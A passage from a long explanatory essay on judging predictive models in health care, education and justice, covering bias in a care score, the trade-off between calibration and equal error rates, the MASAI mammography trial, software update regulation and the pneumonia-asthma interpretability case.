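After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The two teams then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They began working together on a better version and hoped to include it in a later release, but the 2019 paper is not evidence that hospitals adopted the new target.

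A better prediction target still doesn't measure who benefits. The hospital assumed that the sickest patients would gain most from the programme, and Wisconsin assumed that the pupils at highest risk would gain most from help. Testing these assumptions requires either a trial or predictions of the outcome with and without help, as for the radiotherapy patients. The 84% reduction in the excess was calculated from past records, so it doesn't show that any patient became healthier.

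### Calibration and equal error rates

Obermeyer and colleagues asked whether a given score meant the same thing for Black and white patients, which is calibration by group. People may also want equal error rates, so that someone who would do well without help is equally likely to be flagged regardless of group. In general, a model can't meet both requirements.

The invented example below uses the graduation rates of Wisconsin's high-risk and low-risk pupils. The labels mean the same thing in both groups, but more pupils in group B are at high risk.

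| | Group A (1,000 pupils) | Group B (1,000 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | 100 | 500 |
| High-risk pupils who don't graduate on time | 30 (30%) | 150 (30%) |
| Low-risk pupils who don't graduate on time | 27 of 900 (3%) | 15 of 500 (3%) |
| Graduates with a high-risk label | 70 of 943 (7%) | 350 of 835 (42%) |
| Non-graduates with a low-risk label | 27 of 57 (47%) | 15 of 165 (9%) |

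A graduate in group B is about six times as likely as one in group A to have been labeled high-risk, while a pupil who fails is about five times as likely to have been missed in group A as in group B.

To see why, let p be the share of a group that doesn't graduate, s the label's sensitivity and v its positive predictive value. Among N pupils, the label catches spN of those who won't graduate, and each of them comes with (1 − v)/v false alarms. Dividing by the number of graduates, (1 − p)N, gives

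share of graduates flagged = s × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v.

If v and s are the same in both groups but p differs, the share of graduates flagged must also differ, unless the label is never wrong. In that case v is 1 and no graduates are flagged in either group.

A school could make the false-alarm rates equal by removing the high-risk label from 412 of the 500 group B pupils who have it. But if it chose them at random, 139 of the group's 165 non-graduates would be labelled low-risk, and 15% of the group's low-risk pupils would fail to graduate, instead of 3%.

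*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a score meant to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. The news organisation ProPublica showed that the score's error rates differed by race and called it discriminatory. The company that sold it replied that the score was calibrated. Both could be right about the numbers, because a calibrated score cannot also have equal error rates when groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect. Loftus and colleagues add that neither calibration nor equal error rates would stop a model from preserving a bias in the outcome itself, for example if the police are more likely to decide that members of a minority have broken their parole.

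Which error matters more depends on what happens to the pupils who are labelled. If they get tutoring, missing a pupil who needs it is the worse mistake, and group A has more reason to complain. If they face stigma or are moved to a separate classroom, wrongly labelling a pupil is worse, so group B has the stronger complaint.

### Why the total is not enough

Suppose the schools in this example have 100 tutoring places for their 600 high-risk pupils, and tutoring helps each of them equally. The schools could tutor every high-risk pupil in group A and none in group B, or they could draw lots, which would give group A about 17 places and group B about 83. Both policies have the same expected utility, but few parents in group B would find the first one acceptable.

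Wisconsin's scores could have a similar effect. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, white pupils had a score of about 35% and non-white pupils about 60%. The model was more accurate for non-white pupils, with an error of about 20 points instead of 45. Both scores are low enough for a high-risk label, but a school that worked through its list from the lowest score upwards would reach the white pupils first, even though both groups were at equal risk. Perdomo and colleagues found this pattern across the whole range of scores, and similar patterns for disabled pupils and for those who qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. They recommend correcting the scores, though it is unclear whether the error has widened the gaps in graduation.

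This and another finding about the same system can both be true, although they seem to conflict. False alarms were 42 percentage points more common for Black pupils than for white pupils, and 18 points more common for Hispanic pupils, according to Privacy International. The findings are compatible if these figures refer to the share of graduates who were flagged, as seems likely. In the year before The Markup's report, 94% of white pupils and 71% of Black pupils graduated on time. Many more Black pupils therefore have low scores, and many of those pupils graduate, as in group B. At the same time, a Black pupil may rank below a white pupil with the same chance of graduating. The state's spokesperson told The Markup that the system reflects inequalities in society and that the department needs such tools to reduce them. Those inequalities may explain the difference in false alarms, but not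 why the scores rank pupils at equal risk differently.

One response is to include fairness in the quantity that a decision-maker maximises. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, use

utility − (λ/2) × (b₀ − b₁)²,

where b₀ and b₁ are the benefits to the two groups and λ is the weight on equality between them. If λ is zero, only the total counts. In their main version, a group's benefit is the share of its members who get a favourable decision. Applied to the tutoring example, this would give each group 50 places, enough for half of the high-risk pupils in group A but only a tenth of those in group B. If the benefit were instead the share of high-risk pupils who get a place, the formula would favour the lottery's split of 17 and 83. People have to choose both λ and the meaning of "benefit".

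### Less discriminatory alternatives

American discrimination law can handle such cases without an agreed measure of fairness. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) explains how this worked in employment, lending and housing as of 2024. In a lending case, a rejected applicant first shows that the lender approves one group less often than another. The lender may answer that its model serves a legitimate purpose, such as predicting who will repay. The applicant can still win by showing that another model would serve that purpose equally well with a smaller gap between the groups.

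Such models often exist, because many models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people. Laufer and colleagues trained alternative models with random variations and found that this sometimes reduced the gap on new data at no cost to the lender. Finding the model with the smallest possible gap can be computationally infeasible, but a company doesn't need the best model to improve on the one it has. Laufer and colleagues consider only models with the same target. In the health-care example, the improvement came from changing the target, and they note that an applicant could challenge the choice of target as well.

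Proving that an alternative model is equally good is harder than it seems. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves every past applicant who repaid, rejects every past applicant who didn't, and approves all new applicants. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and treats all groups alike on the new data, but no lender could use it. Testing on held-out cases would expose it, but by the time of a lawsuit both sides have seen the data. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court has to judge whether a proposed model would work on future applicants, for instance by asking whether it is much more complicated than the original.

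New outcomes may not help, because a bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that if an old rule turned away a group that would mostly have repaid, a model trained on its records can keep rejecting that group indefinitely. They propose approving some applicants at random, which loses the bank money on some loans but gives it the missing data. Wisconsin's schools don't have this problem, because they find out whether every pupil graduates.

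### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates such systems without waiting for a lawsuit. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists education and access to essential services among the fields concerned. Whether a particular dropout warning or care score counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose.

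Accuracy is only one of the requirements. A provider must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must look for and prevent or correct biases in its data that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination. It must also document the system, keep logs, make human oversight possible and check that the system complies before selling it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that providers still need a plan for monitoring the system after release. Public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act Delay Explained 2026* places this duty on the same timetable as the other rules for these fields.

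Checking for bias may require sensitive data. The American care score did not use race, but Obermeyer and colleagues could discover the disparity only because the hospital had recorded patients' race. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets providers and users of AI systems process data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must restrict access and delete the data afterwards.

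The Act does not specify whether a score should be calibrated or have equal error rates, and it does not require a trial showing that the people selected benefit. A provider could therefore comply with a score like Wisconsin's without knowing whether it helps students graduate.

The same amendment postponed the high-risk requirements for education, essential services and the other listed fields from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the requirements apply from 2 August 2028. A system in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

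## Breast screening with AI: a randomised trial

Nobody knows whether Wisconsin's warnings help pupils graduate. The evidence on AI in breast screening is better, because Swedish researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with or without an AI system and followed them for two years.

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every few years. In Europe, two radiologists usually read each mammogram independently (double reading). If the images look suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests. Radiologists are scarce, so needing fewer readings would help a programme even if it found no more cancers.

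An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. They are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Radiologists missed some of these tumours, while others grew too fast to be visible earlier. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), radiologists could have spotted an estimated 20–30% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram.

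Finding more cancers at screening does not by itself show a benefit. Suppose a woman will die of breast cancer at 70 whatever her doctors do. If they find the cancer when she is 62 instead of 66, she lives with the diagnosis for four more years but does not live any longer. Screening can also find tumours that would never have caused harm, which is called overdiagnosis and can lead to unnecessary surgery. If an AI system finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear between screenings, so the rate of these interval cancers is a better test.

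### How the trial worked

The MASAI trial tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara, a commercial system from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, at four Swedish sites. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women's mammograms to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening …*).

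In the AI group, Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read almost all the others. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they looked at the images before switching on marks that showed suspicious areas. Under the protocol, they were supposed to recall women with scores in roughly the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

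Random assignment makes large groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody has recorded, so later differences must come from the way the mammograms were read or from chance. The sepsis alarm's retrospective tests did not compare randomly assigned groups. The researchers also kept women in their assigned groups for the analysis, including 342 whose images Transpara failed to process, so the results include the effects of those failures. One weakness is that the radiologists knew which group each mammogram came from and may have read more carefully in one group than in the other.

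*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The table combines them with the earlier figures from Hernström and colleagues.

| | AI-supported reading (53,043 women) | Double reading (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
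| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the clinic did not recall. Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

### Showing that a method is not much worse

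MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. This design made sense because fewer readings would be valuable even if the results were only about as good. The researchers set a margin of 20% in advance, so the AI-supported method would pass only if the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of interval-cancer rates lay entirely below 1.20.

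The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. If the groups have a and b interval cancers, the confidence interval is approximately

ratio × exp(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)).

For 82 and 93 cancers, this gives a range of 0.65 to 1.18, or from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The upper limit is below 1.20, so the trial supports the claim that AI-supported reading is not much worse. But the range includes 1, so the reported 12% reduction is compatible with no difference.

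AI-supported reading passed narrowly. Two more interval cancers in the AI group (84 instead of 82) would have raised the upper limit to 1.21, and the trial would have failed. If the rates in the two groups had been identical, each group would have needed about 230 interval cancers for the trial to pass.

Several reports overstate the result. ecancer says that AI-supported screening reduces these diagnoses by 12%, and Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer*, calls the decrease significant. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, correctly calls it nonsignificant.

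A reduction in interval cancers would have been hard to prove. If only 20–30% of them are visible on the earlier mammogram, even perfect reading could prevent no more than that share. A trial with this many interval cancers would detect a 20% reduction only about 30% of the time, and a 30% reduction about 60% of the time.

The margin is also a value judgement, like the threshold for a biopsy. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean one more interval cancer for every 2,800 or so women screened. In exchange, radiologists would do about 2,600 fewer readings. The trial can't determine whether that trade is acceptable.

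### Overdiagnosis and deaths

Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group than in the control group, but only 11 fewer appeared in the AI group over the following two years. The AI group therefore had 65 more diagnosed cancers in total, although the two groups should have had about the same number at the start. Chance may account for some of the difference. The control group may also have similar cancers that doctors will find later, and some of the extra cancers in the AI group may be overdiagnosed.

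Overdiagnosis could account for some of the rise in sensitivity, because an overdiagnosed tumour counts as a success. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, or 338/420 in the AI group. If all 65 extra cancers were harmless, excluding them would give a sensitivity of 273/355, or 77%, and chance could explain the remaining lead over double reading.

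After the interim results in 2023, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre asked which types of cancer the AI group's radiologists had found, because a similar mix in both groups would reduce fears of overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues later reported that most of the extra cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group had 23 more in situ cancers, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, but no more of the low-grade ones that are most likely to be harmless. It also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the control group.

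The expert panel thinks these findings suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade, so some overdiagnosis remains possible. Researchers also disagree about how common overdiagnosis is in ordinary screening. Allegretto's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* reports a British estimate of 3.7% of cancers found at screening, while AuntMinnie's *Cochrane group again takes aim at breast screening* (2017) reports an estimate of one-third. Further screening rounds will help, but a harmless tumour missed in one round may be found in the next, so a firm answer requires longer follow-up.

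Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer either. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science that the interval-cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". The cardiologist Eric Topol agrees in *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I*, but accepts that nobody has shown an improvement in survival. They may be right about the measure, but the trial did not establish that interval cancers fell. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, 43 compared with 59. This is encouraging, but the same formula gives a range of 0.49 to 1.08 for the ratio, which again includes 1, meaning no difference.

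### A result about a workflow

MASAI tested a workflow that included the rule for assigning one or two readers, the marks on the images and the radiologists' judgement. The radiologists played a large part, since recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have meant about 3,800 recalls instead of 1,110. A certificate based on the trial would therefore have to cover the whole workflow and could not certify that Transpara is safe to use in other ways.

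Hernström and colleagues cite studies of other workflows in Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI to the reading process increased detection by only 4–5%. They suggest that differences in the software and in how radiologists used it may explain the smaller increase.

The trial took place in one country with a low recall rate, used one make of mammography machine, and involved mostly experienced radiologists. ecancer reports that the researchers acknowledge these limits and the lack of data on race and ethnicity. The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez makes similar points in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves …* (2026), but still considers the trial stronger evidence than earlier technical studies.

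Scores on stored images also vary between settings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, found an average AUC of about 0.89 for AI systems working alone, but the AUC in a new setting could plausibly be from 0.73 to 0.96. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a British test of a Google system. The system did well on 115,973 past mammograms, but when the researchers ran it on new cases at 12 sites, they had to reset its threshold because of a distribution shift.

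In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so replacing a second reader would save nothing. Two of the American radiologists whom Hall interviewed raised this point, and one called for more trials with single readers. MASAI did not compare one radiologist using AI with one working alone. An American trial would therefore provide new evidence, although Topol argues that the existing evidence already justifies using AI for all mammograms and that giving a control group no AI might even be unethical. Topol mentions an American trial with 400,000 women and a Norwegian one with 140,000, both of which use Transpara.

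### What it would cost

Whether AI saves money depends on the software's price and who pays. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection in the UK breast screening programme* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) simulated British screening using results from a different AI system in another Swedish study. Replacing one of the two readers with AI saved £31 per woman over her lifetime and added the equivalent of less than two hours of healthy life. Replacing both readers saved £160, but it was unclear whether this improved or worsened health.

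In the model, a reading costs about £25 and AI costs about £6 per examination. At those prices, MASAI's workflow would save roughly £23 in reading time per woman, well above the cost of the AI, before counting any change in treatment. The simulation also predicts fewer cancer deaths, but that prediction depends on assumptions about how earlier detection affects survival, so it can't replace data on deaths.

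Olga Oikonomidou, a breast cancer researcher at the University of Edinburgh, cautions in Farrant (2026), *AI may help detect aggressive breast cancers earlier, researchers say*, that AI is not a low-cost alternative and needs to be tested as rigorously as medicines. A radiologist in Hall's article notes that American insurers do not reimburse the cost of introducing AI.

### When the software changes

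Version 2.1 of Transpara became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before MASAI's final results came out. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 on 117,709 past examinations from Norway. The AUC rose from 0.908 to 0.928. Version 2.1 gave 689 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening a score of 10, while version 1.7 gave that score to 642.

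The new version gave a score of 10 to only 89 of the 200 interval cancers, compared with 90 before. Of these cancers, 23 moved up to a score of 10 and 24 moved down from it. Under MASAI's rule, the 24 mammograms that moved down would have had one reader instead of two. Larsen and colleagues think the new version might lead to even higher detection than in MASAI, but they had no data on how radiologists would respond to its scores, so the effect on recalls and false alarms is unknown.

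The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not usually require a trial like MASAI before such software goes on sale. It clears most AI products for reading mammograms through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The evidence usually comes from tests on stored images with known outcomes, and often also from a reader study, in which radiologists read the same images with and without the software.

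*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a reader study in which AI raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%. Specificity in MASAI was 98.5%, which shows how different a reader study can be from real screening. Reader studies usually include far more cancers than radiologists would normally see, and nobody's treatment depends on the readings.

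Devices with no equivalent on the market can use a separate route called De Novo. Topol reports that the FDA used it in 2025 to authorise CLARITY Breast on the basis of about 420,000 mammograms. The device predicts a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer.

A manufacturer that changes a cleared device normally has to apply again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since the law changed in 2022, it can instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will test each one and what results it must achieve, and assesses the risks. The manufacturer can then release updates that follow the plan without applying again. A change outside the plan, such as letting the software read mammograms without a radiologist, would still need a new application.

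If such a plan required only a higher AUC, Transpara 2.1 would pass on the Norwegian data. If it also required the new version to flag at least as many interval cancers as the old one, version 2.1 would fail by one cancer. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the plan would need a non-inferiority margin of its own.

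## The pneumonia model and asthma: inspecting what was learned

A plan for updating breast-screening software uses outputs to evaluate each new version. People can also examine how a model computes its answers, and a well-known argument for doing so comes from a medical project of the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, which Rich Caruana had joined as a graduate student.

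Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and safer for patients who don't need a hospital. The most accurate models were neural networks, whose layers of calculations involve too many weights for a person to follow. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers judged the networks too risky for patients and chose logistic regression.

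Their reason came from a third method, which was less accurate but produced if-then rules that people could read. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well enough to more than offset their extra risk. If doctors had used the rule to decide whom to send home, these patients would have lost the care that had lowered their risk.

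### Why held-out patients did not expose the problem

The held-out patients came from the same hospitals and received the same care, so the asthma pattern held for them too. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have asthma. Five of them die under intensive care, but 20 would die at home. Of the other 900 patients, 99 die, or 11%. We can compare two invented models that predict risk from asthma alone.

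| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk with asthma | 5% | 20% |
| Predicted risk without asthma | 11% | 11% |
| AUC on held-out patients | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Calibrated on held-out patients | Yes | No |

Model 1 scores better on both measures, and testing it on more patients from these hospitals would only make that result more certain. But if doctors use its predictions to send home everyone with a risk below 8%, all 100 patients with asthma go home, and 15 more of them die. Model 2 gives the relevant risk for this decision because, as in the radiotherapy example, the decision changes the treatment that affects the outcome.

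An insurer that wants to forecast deaths under existing care should prefer Model 1. Caruana makes the same distinction about a later pneumonia model in his talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. That model is correct for actuarial use but needs repair before it guides treatment.

The 1990s researchers assumed that the neural network had also learned the asthma pattern. They were probably right, since the pattern improved predictions. They could have dealt with it by retraining the network without the asthma patients or the asthma input, but they worried about patterns they didn't know about. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and the network might then recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see and change the weight it gave to asthma.

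This caution meant accepting a large drop in AUC, from 0.86 to 0.77. A model that ranks patients less accurately may lead doctors to send home some who need hospital care. The researchers had no estimate of how many patients the unknown patterns would harm, so they could not compare the two risks.

### A model that people can read and edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to another of the project's datasets with a generalised additive model. Such a model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. Their version also includes terms for some pairs of inputs. If p is the predicted probability of death,

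log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of death. The constant β₀ sets the baseline, each fⱼ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid of values for a pair of inputs. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

Each term's graph shows how many points to add to the score for a patient's value. A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to a score of about −2.2. The age curve subtracts about 0.27 points for patients under 50 and adds about 0.35 at age 86. If all other terms are zero, the risk is 7.8% for a patient under 50 and 13.6% for an 86-year-old. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises a 10% risk to 23% or more.

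Pairs of inputs matter when the effect of one input depends on another. Among patients without cancer, for example, the predicted risk rises with age, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. Caruana and colleagues first fitted the single-input curves, then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs by how well they accounted for the remaining errors. They kept ten, so the model had 56 terms.

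The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% died. Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 and tested on the other 4,352. They also applied the method to a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving.

| Model | AUC for pneumonia deaths | AUC for readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
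| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.857 | 0.783 |

The differences for pneumonia are small. With roughly 470 deaths among the test patients, each AUC has a margin of error of about 0.02, though the differences between models are more certain than that because the models were tested on the same patients. The project's neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, and the additive model had nearly the same advantage. On these data, at least, using a model that people could read sacrificed little or no accuracy.

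The asthma pattern appeared again, as a negative term on its own graph. Someone editing the model can set this term to zero or make it positive. If the term were −0.3, for illustration, an otherwise average patient with asthma would have a predicted risk of 7.6%. Setting it to zero would raise the risk to 10%, and setting it to +0.5 would raise it to 15.5%. The other terms stay the same, and because each term averages zero over the training patients, deleting one does not shift the average score.

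Caruana advises against removing asthma from the data before training, because the model could then recover part of the pattern from related inputs, such as wheezing, where the pattern would be harder to see. He recommends leaving suspect inputs in, letting the model become as biased as it can, and editing it afterwards.

### Other suspect patterns

The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that a model combining several such patterns could rate a 105-year-old with asthma, heart disease and a blocked airway as low risk.

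The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently entered zero for everyone they considered normal. Predicted risk also jumped at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might come from changes in insurance or activity after retirement, and the second from doctors treating patients over 85 differently. They also warn that overfitting or unmeasured variables could have caused the jumps.

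A person can read the pneumonia model's 56 graphs, but the readmission model had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues therefore looked at three patients and the six terms that added most to each one's risk. This helps explain individual predictions, but it could easily miss a dangerous term that affects few patients.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes software that lets doctors edit such models by dragging parts of the graphs. In one example, a doctor corrected a model that used data on 26,564 children to predict which children will receive treatment for sepsis. The predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F (about 39.4 to 40°C). The doctor could see no physiological reason for this and suspected that colleagues had delayed treatment while waiting to see whether drugs brought the fever down. The doctor flattened the dip because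 it might lead colleagues to think children in that range were healthier than they were.

The software records every edit, lets users undo it, and shows how it changes the model's performance for different groups of patients. Editors can use these features to catch mistakes, such as an edit meant for old people that mostly affects women. But when a pattern reflects past treatment, the right edit may lower the measured performance, as happened with Model 2 in the asthma example. Editors therefore can't use the score to tell whether such an edit is good, and have to rely on medical knowledge or new evidence.

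### How dangerous is asthma?

Medical knowledge can also be incomplete. Caruana and colleagues attribute the asthma pattern to intensive care and state that asthmatics have a much higher risk if they are not hospitalized. Wang and colleagues write more cautiously that researchers "suspect" that earlier care explains the pattern.

Later studies of other serious infections leave room for doubt. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* compared people with severe sepsis, all in intensive care. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4% of the 2,327 without asthma. Access to intensive care can't explain this gap, though doctors may have admitted the asthma patients earlier in their illness. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, which pooled Spanish studies of COVID-19, found that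 the odds of death were 22% lower for patients with asthma (95% confidence interval 12% to 31%).

Neither study shows what would happen to asthmatics with pneumonia who stayed at home, and sending them home on this evidence would be reckless. But the studies do make it uncertain how much the model's asthma term should be corrected. Although reading the model revealed a pattern that needed an explanation, researchers would need data on similar patients who received different care to find the right value for the term.

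### The dispute over black boxes

A black box model is one that is too complicated for people to understand or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such models are rarely necessary. When the inputs are meaningful facts, such as age or blood pressure, simple and complex models usually perform about equally well. Being able to read a model can improve accuracy, because it helps people notice and fix errors in the data. Rudin reports that this happened in a project to predict electrical failures in New York, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%.

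Rudin's main criminal-justice example is COMPAS, the reoffending score at the centre of the dispute over error rates. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if people enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake. A learned model with three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, was about as accurate on data from one Florida county, and a defendant could check it by hand.

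Many companies instead offer an after-the-fact explanation from a second method, which approximates the black box or highlights the inputs that influenced it. Rudin objects that such an explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the original model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten. It can also match the model's predictions for the wrong reasons. ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the formula could have matched the score even if COMPAS never used race directly.

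Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require developers to report how well interpretable models do on the same task.

The philosopher Alex John London thinks medicine should put performance first. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. They have also trusted explanations that were wrong. Surgeons long removed more breast tissue than necessary on the plausible theory that this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) recount in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for the lost accuracy.

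London also draws a different lesson from the asthma case, arguing that the model correctly predicted deaths under standard care and that the mistake was to expect it to predict deaths without that care. London's remedy is to use each model only for the task it was tested on, and to compare it with existing care in a prospective trial. Reading the model might even do harm if a doctor mistakes its associations for causes.

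This is right about where the error lay. But the 1990s researchers found the mismatch by reading a rule, whereas a trial would have revealed it through patients' deaths. A trial could also miss harm to a small group if most other patients did better. Inspecting a model before a trial is therefore useful even to someone who accepts London's standard.

Rudin and London disagree less than their language suggests. London objects to giving up accuracy, but Rudin's proposed rule applies only when a readable model is as accurate as the alternative. Both could accept the additive model for the 14,199 pneumonia patients. They would disagree about the project's other dataset if no readable model could match the neural network's AUC of 0.86.

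Hatherley and colleagues accept that the comparison with drugs is a strong argument against banning black boxes, but dispute that a more accurate model necessarily benefits patients more. Doctors may ignore a model they don't understand, even if it is usually right, so a less accurate model that they use well could help more patients. This is plausible, and the sepsis trials show how much depends on staff, but Hatherley and colleagues offer it as a possibility, not a measured result.

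Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, puts the point more formally. If C is the set of interpretable models and H the set of all models, then

lowest error in C ≥ lowest error in H,

because every model in C is also in H. But this concerns the models' errors. When a doctor makes the final decision, what counts is the error of the doctor and model together, and that can be lower with a less accurate model if the doctor can tell when to overrule it. Simplicity doesn't guarantee this. Fazelpour cites a study in which people lost trust in predictions after learning that they came from a simple decision tree.

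### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Experiments can test whether doctors can tell when to overrule a model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Everyone saw the same flats and the same predictions. Some also saw the model's formula, and the model used either two or eight facts about each flat.

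People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely. The last two flats in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected these errors less than those who couldn't. The extra detail probably distracted them, since the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out that the flats were unusual. The participants were members of the public pricing flats, so doctors might behave differently.

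The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial in which clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with highlighted images as explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. The explanations may have helped a little against the biased model, but the 95% confidence interval for that improvement ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points. Clinicians still followed the model when some of the highlighted areas were plainly irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as those showing signs of low bone density.

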